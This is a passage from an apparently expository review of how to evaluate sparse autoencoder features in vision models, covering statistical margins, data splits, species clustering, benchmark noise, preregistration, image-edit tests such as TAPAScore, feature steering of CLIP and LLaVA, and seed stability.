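An estimated 4,600 of the 24,576 features, or 19%, would pass. The estimated rate is 26% among features that fire at all and 60% in the most active band. Of the features actually tested, 37% passed, but that figure doesn't represent any real population of features because the researcher oversampled the frequent bands. A random sample of 300 drawn without bands would have included about 80 dead features and only about 24 of the most active ones. Someone who looks up the features active in a photograph will mostly see frequent ones, so 60% may be closer to the pass rate among the features they see.

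An average doesn't show how scores are distributed across features. A mean F1 of 0.30 could come from features that all score about 0.30, or from a third that score 0.90 and two-thirds that score zero. A histogram shows the difference. A report should also give separate counts of dead features and features without a matching label.

The size of the full dictionary also matters when correcting for the number of tests. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) describes SAEs trained on natural video and tested on simple clips of a moving ball. Most features never fired on the clips, but the correction still used the full dictionary size, which is the cautious choice.

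### The margin of error

For a share $p$ estimated from $n$ independent cases, a 95% interval extends by about $m$ on either side:

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \qquad n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The margin is widest when $p$ is 0.5. With 400 randomly drawn features, it is then $1.96\sqrt{0.25/400}$, or 0.049, so 400 features are enough to estimate the share that pass to within about 5 percentage points. The margin is nearly the same for a dictionary of 24,576 features as for one of a million. Halving it takes four times as many features.

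For images, $n$ is usually much smaller than the size of the dataset. CUB's standard test split has 5,794 photographs (*Clarity* (2026) rounds this to 5,790). Recall depends only on the positives, and an attribute present in 1% of the photographs has just 58. If the feature fires on half of them, the margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/58}$, or 0.13, so the 95% interval for recall runs from 37% to 63%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 385 positives. At 1% frequency, that requires 38,500 photographs, more than three times as many as CUB contains.

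For precision, $n$ is the number of firings. The "striped belly" feature in the first section fired on 40 photographs with a precision of 0.75, and it fired on 60% of the 50 striped birds, a recall of 0.60. Both figures have margins of 13 to 14 points, so another feature with a recall of 0.65 would not be clearly better.

The formula is unreliable near 0 and 1. If a feature fires on all 58 positives, the calculated margin is zero, although a feature with a true recall of 95% would do this about one time in twenty. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative that handles such cases better. F1 isn't a simple share, so its interval usually comes from a bootstrap. The researcher draws as many images as the test set contains, at random from that set and with repeats allowed, then recalculates F1. Doing this a few thousand times shows how much F1 varies.

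### Separate images for training, matching and scoring

A fair test uses one set of images to train the SAE, a second to choose matches and thresholds, and a third to compute the final score.

If a feature is scored on the same matching set used to choose it, the score partly reflects luck. Suppose twenty features each fire on a random half of all birds with striped bellies and on nothing else, so each has a true F1 of 0.67. If the matching set has ten such birds, a typical feature fires on five, but the best of the twenty will most likely fire on eight, for an F1 of 0.89. On new photographs, that feature's F1 would fall back to about 0.67. With 100 striped birds, the best feature would typically fire on about 59, for an F1 of 0.74. The inflation therefore shrinks as the number of positives grows, but increases with the number of features searched. Using the same labels to choose thresholds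 or further features adds to it.

Klotz and colleagues trained their SAEs on the training images of CUB and COCO, but chose and scored each matched set with the same labels. Subtracting an untrained SAE's score removes some, but perhaps not all, of the resulting inflation. Their edited image pairs provide a separate check, because the matches come from the original photographs. But this check measures the response to an edit, so it can't replace an F1 on new photographs.

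Other researchers do use separate data to choose features and to test them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes choosing features for each category with 50 training images and scoring them on the full validation or test set of six image datasets, covering objects, scenes, food, textures and facial expressions. The language-model experiments in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of the text to train the SAE, 20% to choose each feature's concept and 20% for the final test. In particle physics, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks candidate features on one labelled set and re-tests them on another.

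Matching and scoring features on separate images leaves fewer images for scoring. If an SAE has already used CUB's training photographs, splitting the test photographs in half leaves about 29 positives for an attribute found in 1% of them, and the margin of error on a recall of 0.5 grows from 13 to 18 percentage points. Researchers can still score every positive once by matching on the first half and scoring on the second, then swapping the halves and combining the results. The two rounds may produce different matches, so the combined score measures the matching procedure rather than one fixed set of features.

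### Two species are not 58 birds

The margins above treat photographs as independent, but birds of one species share a shape, colours and often a habitat. CUB's test split has about 29 photographs per species, so the 58 positives for a rare attribute could come from two species. Suppose a feature fires on all 29 photographs of one species and none of the other. Its recall is 50%, and the formula gives a range of 37% to 63% for the true value. But the test sampled only two species with the attribute, and on a third the feature might fire on every photograph or on none.

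A common approximation converts the number of images into an effective number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m_s - 1)\rho}$$

Here $m_s$ is the number of positives per species and $\rho$ measures how alike the results are within a species, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 58 positives are spread evenly across ten species and $\rho$ is 0.3, they give about as much information as 24 independent photographs, and the margin on a recall of 0.5 is 20 points instead of 13.

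Resampling whole species avoids having to estimate $\rho$:

1. Draw 200 species from CUB's list of 200, with repeats allowed. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take all the test photographs of each species drawn, as many times as that species appears.
3. Recalculate the score on this collection.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

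If only two species have the attribute, about 13% of the draws will contain neither, and recall will be undefined for those draws. No interval can make up for having so few species, so any table of results should list the number of species next to the number of positives.

Holding out species is a harder test. The researcher chooses matches on some species and scores them on others. A feature that responds to only one striped species will detect almost no striped bellies on the held-out birds. Related species look alike, so holding out whole families is stricter still.

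A low score can have more than one explanation, however. If the SAE has learned separate stripe features for different types of bird and the search used only sparrow images, the matched feature will fail on woodpeckers even though it does respond to stripes on sparrows. The test therefore measures how general a match is. It also measures whether the SAE itself generalizes to new species, but only if those species were missing from the SAE's training images too.

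### How noisy the standard language-model benchmarks are

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) has become the standard suite of tests for SAEs on language models. Chanin audited six of its evaluations, partly by running each one five times on the same SAE. The runs differed only in the evaluation seed, which affects choices such as which features the program samples, so any difference in score was noise.

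From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the gap is convincing at the 95% level:

$$\lvert\Delta\rvert^* = t\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The factor $t$ is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest difference worth believing |
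|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, larger set, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, larger set, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing, standard set, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Probing, standard set, five features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Editing, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Editing, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
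| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most important to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than classifiers for other classes. At the usual setting of ten features, the average score was 0.025, but a difference between scores would have to be about 0.039 to be believable, which is larger than the average score.

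Averaging several evaluation runs lowers these thresholds. By Chanin's formula, three runs per SAE reduce the multiplier from 3.9 to about 2.3, and five reduce it to about 1.5. The paper gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula and would make small differences look more convincing than they are.

The automated interpretability score had a standard deviation of 0.004 across runs when each run drew 1,000 new features, and 0.002 when every run used the same 1,000. The gap was small or absent on three other SAEs, so 1,000 features seem to be enough to keep noise from feature sampling low.

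### Scores that fall with training and SAEs that look alike

Repeating a measurement can't show whether it measures the right thing. Chanin therefore trained four quite different SAEs and scored them at many points during training, assuming that a good measure should rise as training progressed. TPP fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more features removed, though it rose slightly at the usual setting of ten. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) also fell for all four at 50 or more, and for two of them even at ten, its usual setting. He recommends against using either measure.

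He then asked whether the benchmarks could separate SAEs that differ only slightly, as researchers usually need them to. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds per variant. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. For each of 34 measures, he calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from the choice of variant. In simulations with pure noise, that share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

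Only seven of the 34 measures passed this mark. Three measure reconstruction, and one is the share of features that ever fire. The other three are the probing scores on the larger set with one feature and with five, and the overall editing score. For nine measures, the best variant was different for each training seed. With four variants and three seeds, random selection would produce this result 38% of the time, so nine out of 34 is no more than chance would predict.

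Even seven may be an overestimate, because the simulation treats nine checkpoints from one training run as independent when they resemble each other. Training seeds accounted for 26% of the variation in the editing score and variants for 25%, so with only three seeds each, the variants may not really differ on it. The two probing measures are more convincing evidence of a difference, since seeds accounted for only 8% or 9% of their variation. Very different SAEs were easier to rank. The measures agreed moderately on their order, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar SAEs.

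### What carries over to vision

Chanin's thresholds apply to particular measures on language models and should not be used for CUB scores. But vision researchers can use his method of repeating the evaluation, estimating the noise, and comparing it with the difference between the SAEs' scores. The method applies without changes to scores that sample features or use a language model as a judge.

The matching score, by contrast, has no evaluation noise, because it is always the same for a given SAE, set of labels and set of images. It still depends on which photographs and species are in the dataset and on the training run. With DINOv2 on CUB, for example, Klotz and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE's matching score peaked at 256 features, dropped sharply at 512 and partly recovered in larger dictionaries. The dip could be a real effect of dictionary size or the result of an unlucky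 training run, and training several SAEs at each size would help distinguish the two.

The most useful lesson may be that tests should cover a wide range of tasks. The larger probing set has 113 tasks and the standard one has 5, and Chanin attributes much of the larger set's reliability to that difference. CUB has 312 attributes, but they all describe the same birds, and many vary together across species. Adding a dataset of fish or furniture would probably help more than adding another hundred bird attributes.

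### Writing predictions down first

Matching a feature to an attribute involves many choices, such as how to pool patches, which uncertain labels to drop, and how many features to allow in a matched set. A researcher who tries several combinations and reports the best one inflates the result if the scoring images influenced that choice, even if those images were separate from the ones used for matching. Researchers can guard against this with preregistration, which means recording their predictions and the rules for judging them before seeing the data.

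Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, show how this can work for SAEs. They studied whether small networks trained to solve physics equations represent individual terms of their equation, such as the diffusion term. After developing the analysis on one group of equations, they wrote five predictions, with thresholds and scoring rules, into the analysis code. They stored a timestamped record with a hash of that code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. They trained nine networks on three new equations only after storing this record, and the code scored the results automatically.

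To pass, a linear probe's $R^2$ had to exceed the 95th percentile of 23 comparison networks, either untrained or trained on other equations, by at least 0.05. One of the five predictions was that the size of the solution would not pass, because almost any network represents it. All five predictions held, with 23 of 24 items correct. The rules were somewhat lenient, since a prediction counted as confirmed if two-thirds of its items were correct.

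Patil and colleagues also list earlier predictions that failed. For one equation, they expected that removing features aligned with a concept would disturb the solution's fit more than removing comparable features, but removing them disturbed it less. Five successes out of five would be weaker evidence if other predictions had gone unreported. They wrote and tested their own predictions, and they acknowledge that an independent replication would be more convincing.

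A registered test on CUB could fix in advance the attributes, the minimum number of positives and species, the split by species, the matching rule and the baseline. It could also name attributes that should not match, such as one never visible in the photographs. CUB's labels have been public for years, so registration would mean more if the researcher had not yet trained the SAEs or if the final test used newly labelled photographs.

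## Changing one attribute in the image, or one feature in the model

A feature that matches "striped belly" on ordinary photographs may be responding to a species, habitat or colour that tends to accompany stripes. Controlled changes can separate these possibilities. In an image edit, a researcher paints stripes on a plain bird and checks whether the feature activates. In a feature edit, the researcher keeps the photograph the same, changes the feature's value inside the model and checks whether the output changes.

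A feature can pass one test and fail the other. It might activate whenever someone adds stripes to a bird in an image, even though the species classifier doesn't use it. Or suppressing it might change the classifier's answer, even though the feature responds to head shape rather than stripes.

### Blue jays with yellow crowns

Tests that change one attribute of a bird need images of birds that hardly exist. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 such images for *SUB*, to test concept bottleneck models. The dataset pairs 33 CUB species with attributes they normally lack, in 768 combinations with 50 images each.

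An image generator given the prompt "blue jay with a yellow crown" tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images at once from the same starting noise, one of the blue jay and one of a generic bird with a yellow crown. At each step they averaged the generator's predictions for the two images wherever these were similar, and they relaxed this constraint as the images took shape. They kept only the blue jay image. For each combination they generated 500 images, used a vision-language model to identify the attribute in each, and kept the 50 that it identified correctly with the highest confidence. These filters and a human check left 32 of the 45 candidate attributes.

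Ordinary CUB scores can be misleading. One concept bottleneck model was 95.9% accurate on CUB's attributes but recognised the new attribute in only 40.8% of SUB images. A large CLIP model, choosing among the options for a body part, picked the new attribute 45.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. In 26.8% of cases it picked the species' usual attribute, which the picture no longer showed. An SAE trained on CLIP's vectors may therefore fail an image-edit test because CLIP itself barely represents the change.

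However, SUB has no matching images without the changed attribute. Each image shows a new bird in a new pose, so a difference between two images could come from anything in the scene.

### How synCUB and synCOCO were made

Klotz and colleagues built two sets of image pairs that show the same scene before and after one change. For synCUB, they gave Flux2, an image-editing model, a CUB photograph and a reference photograph of another bird with the desired attribute. They prompted the model to copy that attribute and keep the first bird's identity, pose and background unchanged. They started with SUB's 33 species and full list of 45 attributes, and edited 43 of the attributes. SUB's filters had removed at least 11 of those 43, although SUB used a different image generator.

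They then trained a classifier on CUB's attributes and ran it on both images of every pair. They reviewed a pair by hand if the classifier got the edited attributes wrong in either image. The classifier was weak, with an average F1 across attributes of 0.42 on real photographs and 0.28 on edited ones, and it flagged 54% of pairs. The review removed 130 of the original 3,063 pairs, leaving 2,933. Nearly half of these were checked only by the classifier.

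To estimate how many errors remained, the researchers mixed 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs and reviewed them without knowing which were which. They rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones. They conclude that the error rate among unflagged pairs is roughly 10%, though a sample of 150 is compatible with a rate of about 6% to 17%. The flagged pairs that were kept may also include errors, since the original review removed only about 8% of flagged pairs, a much smaller share than the blind review rejected.

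To make synCOCO, Klotz and colleagues used Flux2 to remove objects from COCO photographs. They avoided adding objects because the results would often look absurd, such as a car where a table had been. In each scene, they removed every instance of the category with the fewest instances, choosing the one with the largest area if there was a tie.

They kept only 2,534 of 9,000 pairs, but people never reviewed most of the other 6,466, so those edits didn't necessarily fail. The classifier flagged about 6,500 pairs, and people reviewed just 1,488 of those, prioritizing rare categories. They also reviewed all 2,504 unflagged pairs and rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object was still there. Every pair in the final set has therefore passed a human check. The set covers 79 of COCO's 80 categories, since no edit that removed a computer mouse was kept.

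### Calculating TAPAScore

Klotz and colleagues calculate TAPAScore by finding the matched sets on the original photographs, using one-to-one matching or FBMP, and then checking how the same sets respond to the edited pairs. A set counts as active if at least one of its features fires.

Let $m_{\text{add}}(x)$ be 1 if the added attribute's set is on for image $x$ and 0 if it is off, and define $m_{\text{rem}}(x)$ in the same way for the removed attribute. For $P$ pairs of an original image $x_p$ and an edited image $x'_p$,

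$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \left[m_{\text{add}}(x'_p) - m_{\text{add}}(x_p)\right] \qquad \Delta_{\text{rem}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \left[m_{\text{rem}}(x'_p) - m_{\text{rem}}(x_p)\right]$$

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here are ten invented pairs in which an edit replaces a solid belly with a striped one:

| Matched set | Switches on | Switches off | No change | Average change |
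|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Striped belly" (added) | 6 | 1 | 3 | +0.5 |
| "Solid belly" (removed) | 0 | 4 | 6 | −0.4 |

The score is 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.9. The maximum is 2, which would require the striped set to switch on and the solid set to switch off in all ten pairs. In synCOCO, edits only remove things, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is zero and the maximum is 1. Scores on the two datasets can't be compared directly, because 0.6 would be fairly poor on synCUB but fairly good on synCOCO.

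TAPAScore can reveal that a feature which scores well under matching actually detects species. If a set of features responds only to the heads of certain striped species, painting stripes on a plain bird of another species should not activate it.

A low score is harder to interpret, because a set can't switch off unless it was on before the edit. Suppose the "solid belly" set fired on only five of the ten originals. Its score of 0.4 would then mean that it switched off in four of the five pairs where it could, so it responded well to the edit but had poor recall. Reporting how often each set was on before the edit would help separate the two.

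### Dictionary size and TAPAScore

With FBMP sets of up to three features, the effect of dictionary size depended on the SAE type, the vision model and the dataset:

| SAE type | synCUB with CLIP | synCUB with DINOv2 | synCOCO with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Follows the matching score, which peaks at 512 features | Fairly stable | Falls beyond about 1,024 |
| Matryoshka | Follows the matching score, which peaks at 256 | Highest in the largest dictionaries | Highest at 2,048, but lower than the other types overall |
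| TopK | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls less | Falls beyond about 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | Roughly level | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls moderately | Falls only at 4,096 |

The two scores conflict most clearly for the TopK SAEs on CLIP, whose matching score on CUB kept rising up to 2,048 features while their TAPAScore on synCUB was already dropping. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the larger TopK dictionaries fit the labels better without representing the attributes themselves.

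The two scores may also conflict because they cover different attributes. The matching score averages over all 312, whereas synCUB edits 43, which the researchers chose from the most frequent options for each body part. Features in larger dictionaries fire more rarely, so matching could improve on rare attributes that TAPAScore never tests. Recalculating the matching score for only the 43 edited attributes would show how much of the conflict remains.

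Klotz and colleagues also correlated the two scores across SAE types and dictionary sizes. On synCUB the correlation was positive for every matching method and strongest for FBMP with a $\beta$ of 0.5. On synCOCO it was near zero for FBMP and negative for one-to-one matching. They write in the introduction that the scores are positively correlated, but this holds only on synCUB. In the abstract they recommend moderate dictionary sizes. This fits most of the CLIP results, but the Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv2 did best at the largest sizes.

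A matching score therefore can't replace TAPAScore, and on COCO it barely predicts which SAE will respond best to edits. But four types at six sizes give only 24 points, and repeated training runs might move some of them.

Klotz and colleagues also used TAPAScore to compare FBMP with the matching method that uses activation strength. FBMP scored higher at essentially every dictionary size on both datasets. The comparison favours FBMP somewhat, because TAPAScore itself records only whether features fire. If a feature fired weakly on plain bellies and strongly on striped ones, the score would not count that difference.

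### What else changes in an edited photograph

In every pair, the "before" image is a photograph and the "after" image comes from Flux2, so a feature may respond to a slight loss of texture or a shift in colour that the editing model introduces everywhere.

Some of these effects cancel in synCUB. Suppose smoother textures make every matched set 10 percentage points less likely to fire. $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ then both fall by 0.1, so their difference stays the same. synCOCO has no $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ to offset the fall in $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, so the same artefact would raise the score by 0.1 even if no feature responded to the missing object.

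Random disturbance doesn't cancel as completely. The removed attribute's set is on before the edit more often than it would be for an average bird, so any change that disrupts the SAE's code will tend to switch it off. That would raise the score even if the set weren't responding to the attribute's removal. This effect is probably small, since the untrained SAE scored close to zero on the same pairs, though trained features might be more sensitive to such changes.

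Klotz and colleagues also measured leakage, meaning changes in the matched sets of attributes that the edit should have left alone. They averaged the absolute change over all untouched attributes, so switching on and switching off both count. Leakage was 0.21 on synCUB and 0.12 on synCOCO. On synCUB, it ranged from 0.18 for TopK SAEs to 0.24 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

The drift of 0.21 means that one edit to a bird flips the matched sets of about 65 other attributes, though the paper describes it as low. Some of those flips are legitimate, since a new belly colour can also change the colour of the underparts, which CUB records separately. Others are the same change counted several times, because one feature can belong to several matched sets. The rest could come from editing artefacts or from features that respond to several things.

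The paper doesn't report a control set of pairs in which Flux2 redraws the bird without changing any attribute. Such a control would show how much flipping the editing process causes on its own.

### From a demonstration to a measurement

Stevens and colleagues showed on single photographs that suppressing a feature such as "blue feathers" or "sand" can change a model's prediction. To measure how reliably such edits work, an experimenter should test them on many images, including some not chosen for their clear results. The experimenter should also vary the strength of the edit, since a small one may have no effect and a large one may break the model, record outputs that the edit was not meant to change, and compare the results with edits of equal size in other directions.

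Equal size has an exact meaning here. Changing feature $k$ from $z_k$ to $z'_k$ moves the activation vector by $\lvert z'_k - z_k\rvert\,\lVert w_k\rVert$. A random control moves it by the same distance along a random unit vector $u$:

$$x' = x + \lvert z'_k - z_k\rvert\,\lVert w_k\rVert\, u$$

A random direction is a weak control because, in 768 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any direction the classifier relies on is typically about 0.04. A stricter control is to suppress another feature that is active in the same photograph. Suppose suppressing "blue feathers" changes the prediction on 300 of 500 blue jay photographs, a random edit of equal size changes it on 10, and suppressing a different active feature by the same amount changes it on 175. The success rate is 60%, but the other feature's rate is 35%, so only 25 percentage points are specific to "blue feathers".

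If the experimenter replaces the model's vector with the SAE's output, the unedited reconstruction also needs testing, because the replacement alone can lower accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that a CLIP model's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, fell from 56.6% to between 30.6% and 39.5% when the model received SAE reconstructions. On CUB, it fell from 51.8% to between 47.5% and 49.4%.

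They got better results by keeping the original vector and adding only the change that an edit produces. They multiplied all of an image's active features by the same factor $\gamma$, and accuracy rose to 58.1% on Tiny-ImageNet and 52.7% on CUB. But this gain says little about individual features. Multiplying every active feature by $\gamma$ adds

$$(\gamma - 1)\,W_{\text{dec}}\,z = (\gamma - 1)\left[(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + (\hat{x} - x)\right]$$

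The first part pushes the vector away from $b_{\text{dec}}$, which is roughly the average image, and the second part is reconstruction error. Subtracting the average vector and scaling up what remains would produce the main change without an SAE.

### Making LLaVA see a pencil

Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA's text by editing features. They put a Matryoshka SAE after its CLIP image encoder and set one feature to a chosen value in every patch. When they asked for a love poem about a blank white image, increasing the strength of a "pencil" feature made the poems more and more about pencils. Negative values for a "knife" feature gradually removed the knives from a description of a cutting board.

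They also measured steering on a larger scale by setting one feature at a time to 100 and asking LLaVA to name, in one word, what an image shows. They then used CLIP to compare the word with the sixteen images that activate the feature most. One test used a white image and the SAE's first 1,000 features, and the other used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the first 10 features.

| Condition | White image | ImageNet photographs |
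|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| With steering | 0.259 | 0.263 |

The average similarity was 0.185 for random pairs of an image and a class name, and 0.283 for correct pairs. Steering raised the score on the white image by 0.047, about half of the 0.098 range between those averages. Pach and colleagues understate this result when they describe the improvement as about 22% "when considering the range", because 22% is the increase relative to the unsteered score of 0.212.

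All the measurements use one steering strength, and none compares the chosen feature with a random direction of the same size. They also don't show how much of the original picture LLaVA could still describe. The features tested were the first 1,000, not a random sample. In a Matryoshka SAE this large, these all belong to the first nested group, where features tend to be broad. More specialised features could be easier or harder to steer.

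### How many features can steer CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, counted the features that can push CLIP towards a few particular words. They compared each image with a vocabulary of 5,000 words and converted the similarities into probabilities. They then set a feature to 150 in every patch, a value beyond which nothing more changed, and measured how the probabilities moved. If $P_{iv}$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before the edit and $\tilde{P}_{iv}$ is the probability afterwards, the steerability of a feature is

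$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_v \left(\tilde{P}_{iv} - P_{iv}\right)^2$$

If the probability starts out thinly spread and ends up on a single word, $S$ is close to 1. If it ends up evenly spread over ten words, $S$ is about 0.1, which is the threshold they used. Of the 12,000 last-layer features they tested, 1,322 (11%) passed. About 100, including a "dragon" feature, moved nearly all the probability to one word.

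$S$ doesn't depend on which words gain probability, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score the same as one that promotes "tree" and "forest". Joseph and colleagues point out this limitation and suggest a second measure to detect such mixtures, but leave its development to later work. A high score also doesn't show that the promoted word describes the images on which the feature normally fires.

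A strength of 150 also tests the feature far outside its normal range. At that strength, the output may depend almost entirely on the added direction, and a random direction might also favour one or two words. The steerability results don't include a comparison with random directions.

Joseph and colleagues compared features with CLIP's own neurons, sampling a quarter of each. The roughly 12,000 sampled features could steer the model towards about 550 of the 5,000 words, and the 192 sampled neurons towards about 50. Per unit, the neurons reached nearly six times as many words. The SAE offers more words to steer towards because it has many more features, as the researchers acknowledge when they note that similar shares of features and neurons are steerable.

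### Removing blond hair and lettering

Joseph and colleagues also tested suppression on tasks where CLIP relies on a misleading cue. In CelebA, hair colour can interfere when CLIP classifies faces as male or female. In Waterbirds, which consists of CUB birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the background can mislead CLIP about the type of bird. The researchers chose SAE features that fired more strongly when the cue was present, set them to zero, and measured accuracy in the worst group, the combination of class and cue on which CLIP made the most errors.

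They chose the selection threshold on validation images in two ways. In the strict version, they looked for gains in both overall and worst-group accuracy. In the relaxed version, they accepted losses of up to 4% in other groups. The table shows the best worst-group accuracy across all layers.

| What they set to zero | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
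|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Selected SAE features | 81.1% | 86.7% | 24.6% | 36.6% |
| Selected neurons | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Random SAE features | 77.8% | 78.9% | 22.4% | 22.6% |

This is better evidence than a few edited photographs because it covers whole test sets and includes random features. On CelebA, the best SAE at each of the 12 layers improved on the baseline even in the strict version. But the gains are small in absolute terms. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images. If so, the strict gain is six images and the relaxed gain sixteen. Choosing the best of many layers and SAEs on the test images also inflates the top figures.

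The random control is also weak, because most of the 49,152 features are inactive in any one image, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A fairer comparison would have used random features that were active in the same images, with edits of the same total size.

Joseph and colleagues measured side effects in a third task. Writing "tiger" on a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. When they suppressed 495 features that responded to lettering, accuracy on three sets of such images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. Readers can weigh that drop against the gains, but it doesn't show which other abilities suffered.

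### Turning edited activations back into pictures

Gu and colleagues visualize what a feature edit does. They multiply a feature's value by a factor $\gamma$, but only in the patches that account for 80% of its activation. They make the edit in the second-to-last layer, run the final layer, and pass the resulting patch vectors to a decoder trained to draw an image from them. In three example pictures, amplifying the same feature generally added green herbs, which suggests what its direction represents.

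Edited pictures helped GPT-5.6-Terra predict which of two images would activate a feature more. When it already had examples with high and low activation, adding the edited pictures raised its accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight combinations of dataset and vision model. The largest gain, from 73.0% to 74.8%, was on bird photographs. In the eighth combination, ImageNet with DINOv3, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points.

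The improvement is fairly consistent but small. The comparison also lacks a control with pictures made by editing a different feature, which would show whether the model learned from the specific change or just benefited from more images.

Gu and colleagues then fed the edited pictures back into the vision model to check whether the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction. It had in 64.4% of cases for patch features and 87.0% for class-token features, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The failures could occur because the decoder doesn't draw the change or because the SAE doesn't respond to it. For patch features, a picture that looks like a clear explanation is therefore weak evidence until it passes this check.

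The decoder takes only patch vectors, so the researchers had to edit class-token features indirectly. They worked out how sensitive the class-token feature was to each patch vector, then approximated that pattern using the directions of a limited number of patch-level SAE features. For comparison, they also made edits of the same total size using the full sensitivity pattern, without the SAE. They tested 128 features on five bird photographs each. The table shows the average change in the target feature. Strength is the size of the edit as a share of the combined size of all the patch vectors.

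| Strength | Method | Change inside the model | Change after drawing and re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Without the SAE | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| 1% | 256 SAE directions | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| 3% | Without the SAE | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 3% | 256 SAE directions | 99.8 | 33.9 |

At 1%, the method without the SAE has the larger effect on both measures. At 3%, its effect inside the model nearly doubles, but the decoded picture becomes incoherent and the feature ends up lower than before. Testing at only one of these strengths would have given the wrong impression of which method is more dependable.

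Side effects also depend on the strength of the edit. When edits increased a feature, the target changed most clearly relative to other features at strengths up to about 3%, and stronger edits increasingly affected the other features. When edits decreased a feature, stronger edits were more selective, so results for suppression don't carry over to amplification.

Another experiment shows why a control edit should be the same size as the edit it is compared with. Gu and colleagues edited the patch features that their method ranked most important for a class-token feature, and compared this with editing random active features.

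| Patch features edited | Average size of the edit | Average change in the class-token feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked most important | 396.4 | 7.70 |
| Random active ones | 92.8 | 0.23 |
| Ranked least important | 35.3 | 0.01 |

The top-ranked features had 33 times the effect of the random ones, but their edits were more than four times as large. Per unit of change, they had about eight times the effect. That is still a clear difference, but dividing by size assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the edit, and the results at 1% and 3% show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

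### Joining the two tests

No vision study seems to have run both image edits and feature edits on the same SAE features. Klotz and colleagues suggest part of this as future work, in which changing matched features would control an attribute classifier. Their image pairs also allow a more direct comparison. Painting stripes on a bird changes CLIP's activation vector, and a researcher could measure the cosine similarity between that change and the direction of the "striped belly" feature. If the similarity were no higher than for other features active in the image, the feature might detect stripes reliably without its direction representing them. Suppressing the feature would then be a poor way to test whether CLIP uses stripes.

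## Whether the same features return when training is repeated

Painting stripes on a bird or suppressing a "blue feathers" feature tests features from a single trained SAE. Those features may have no counterpart in an SAE trained from another random seed. To measure how often this happens, researchers train several SAEs that differ only in their seed and look for each feature of one SAE in the others.

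### Comparing two dictionaries

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so feature 4,071 in one SAE has no special connection to feature 4,071 in another. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, but they also have to decide which features to pair. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in the first SAE with the most similar one in the second, so several features can share a partner. One-to-one assignment uses every feature exactly once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. If the two dictionaries have directions $w_i$ and $w'_j$ of length 1, the two average scores are

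$$S_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j \, w_i \cdot w'_j \qquad S_{\text{one}} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i \cdot w'_{\pi(i)}$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. This invented example has three features in each SAE:

| First SAE | "Stripes" | "Water" | "Sky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Striped belly" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "Striped wing" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| "Water" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

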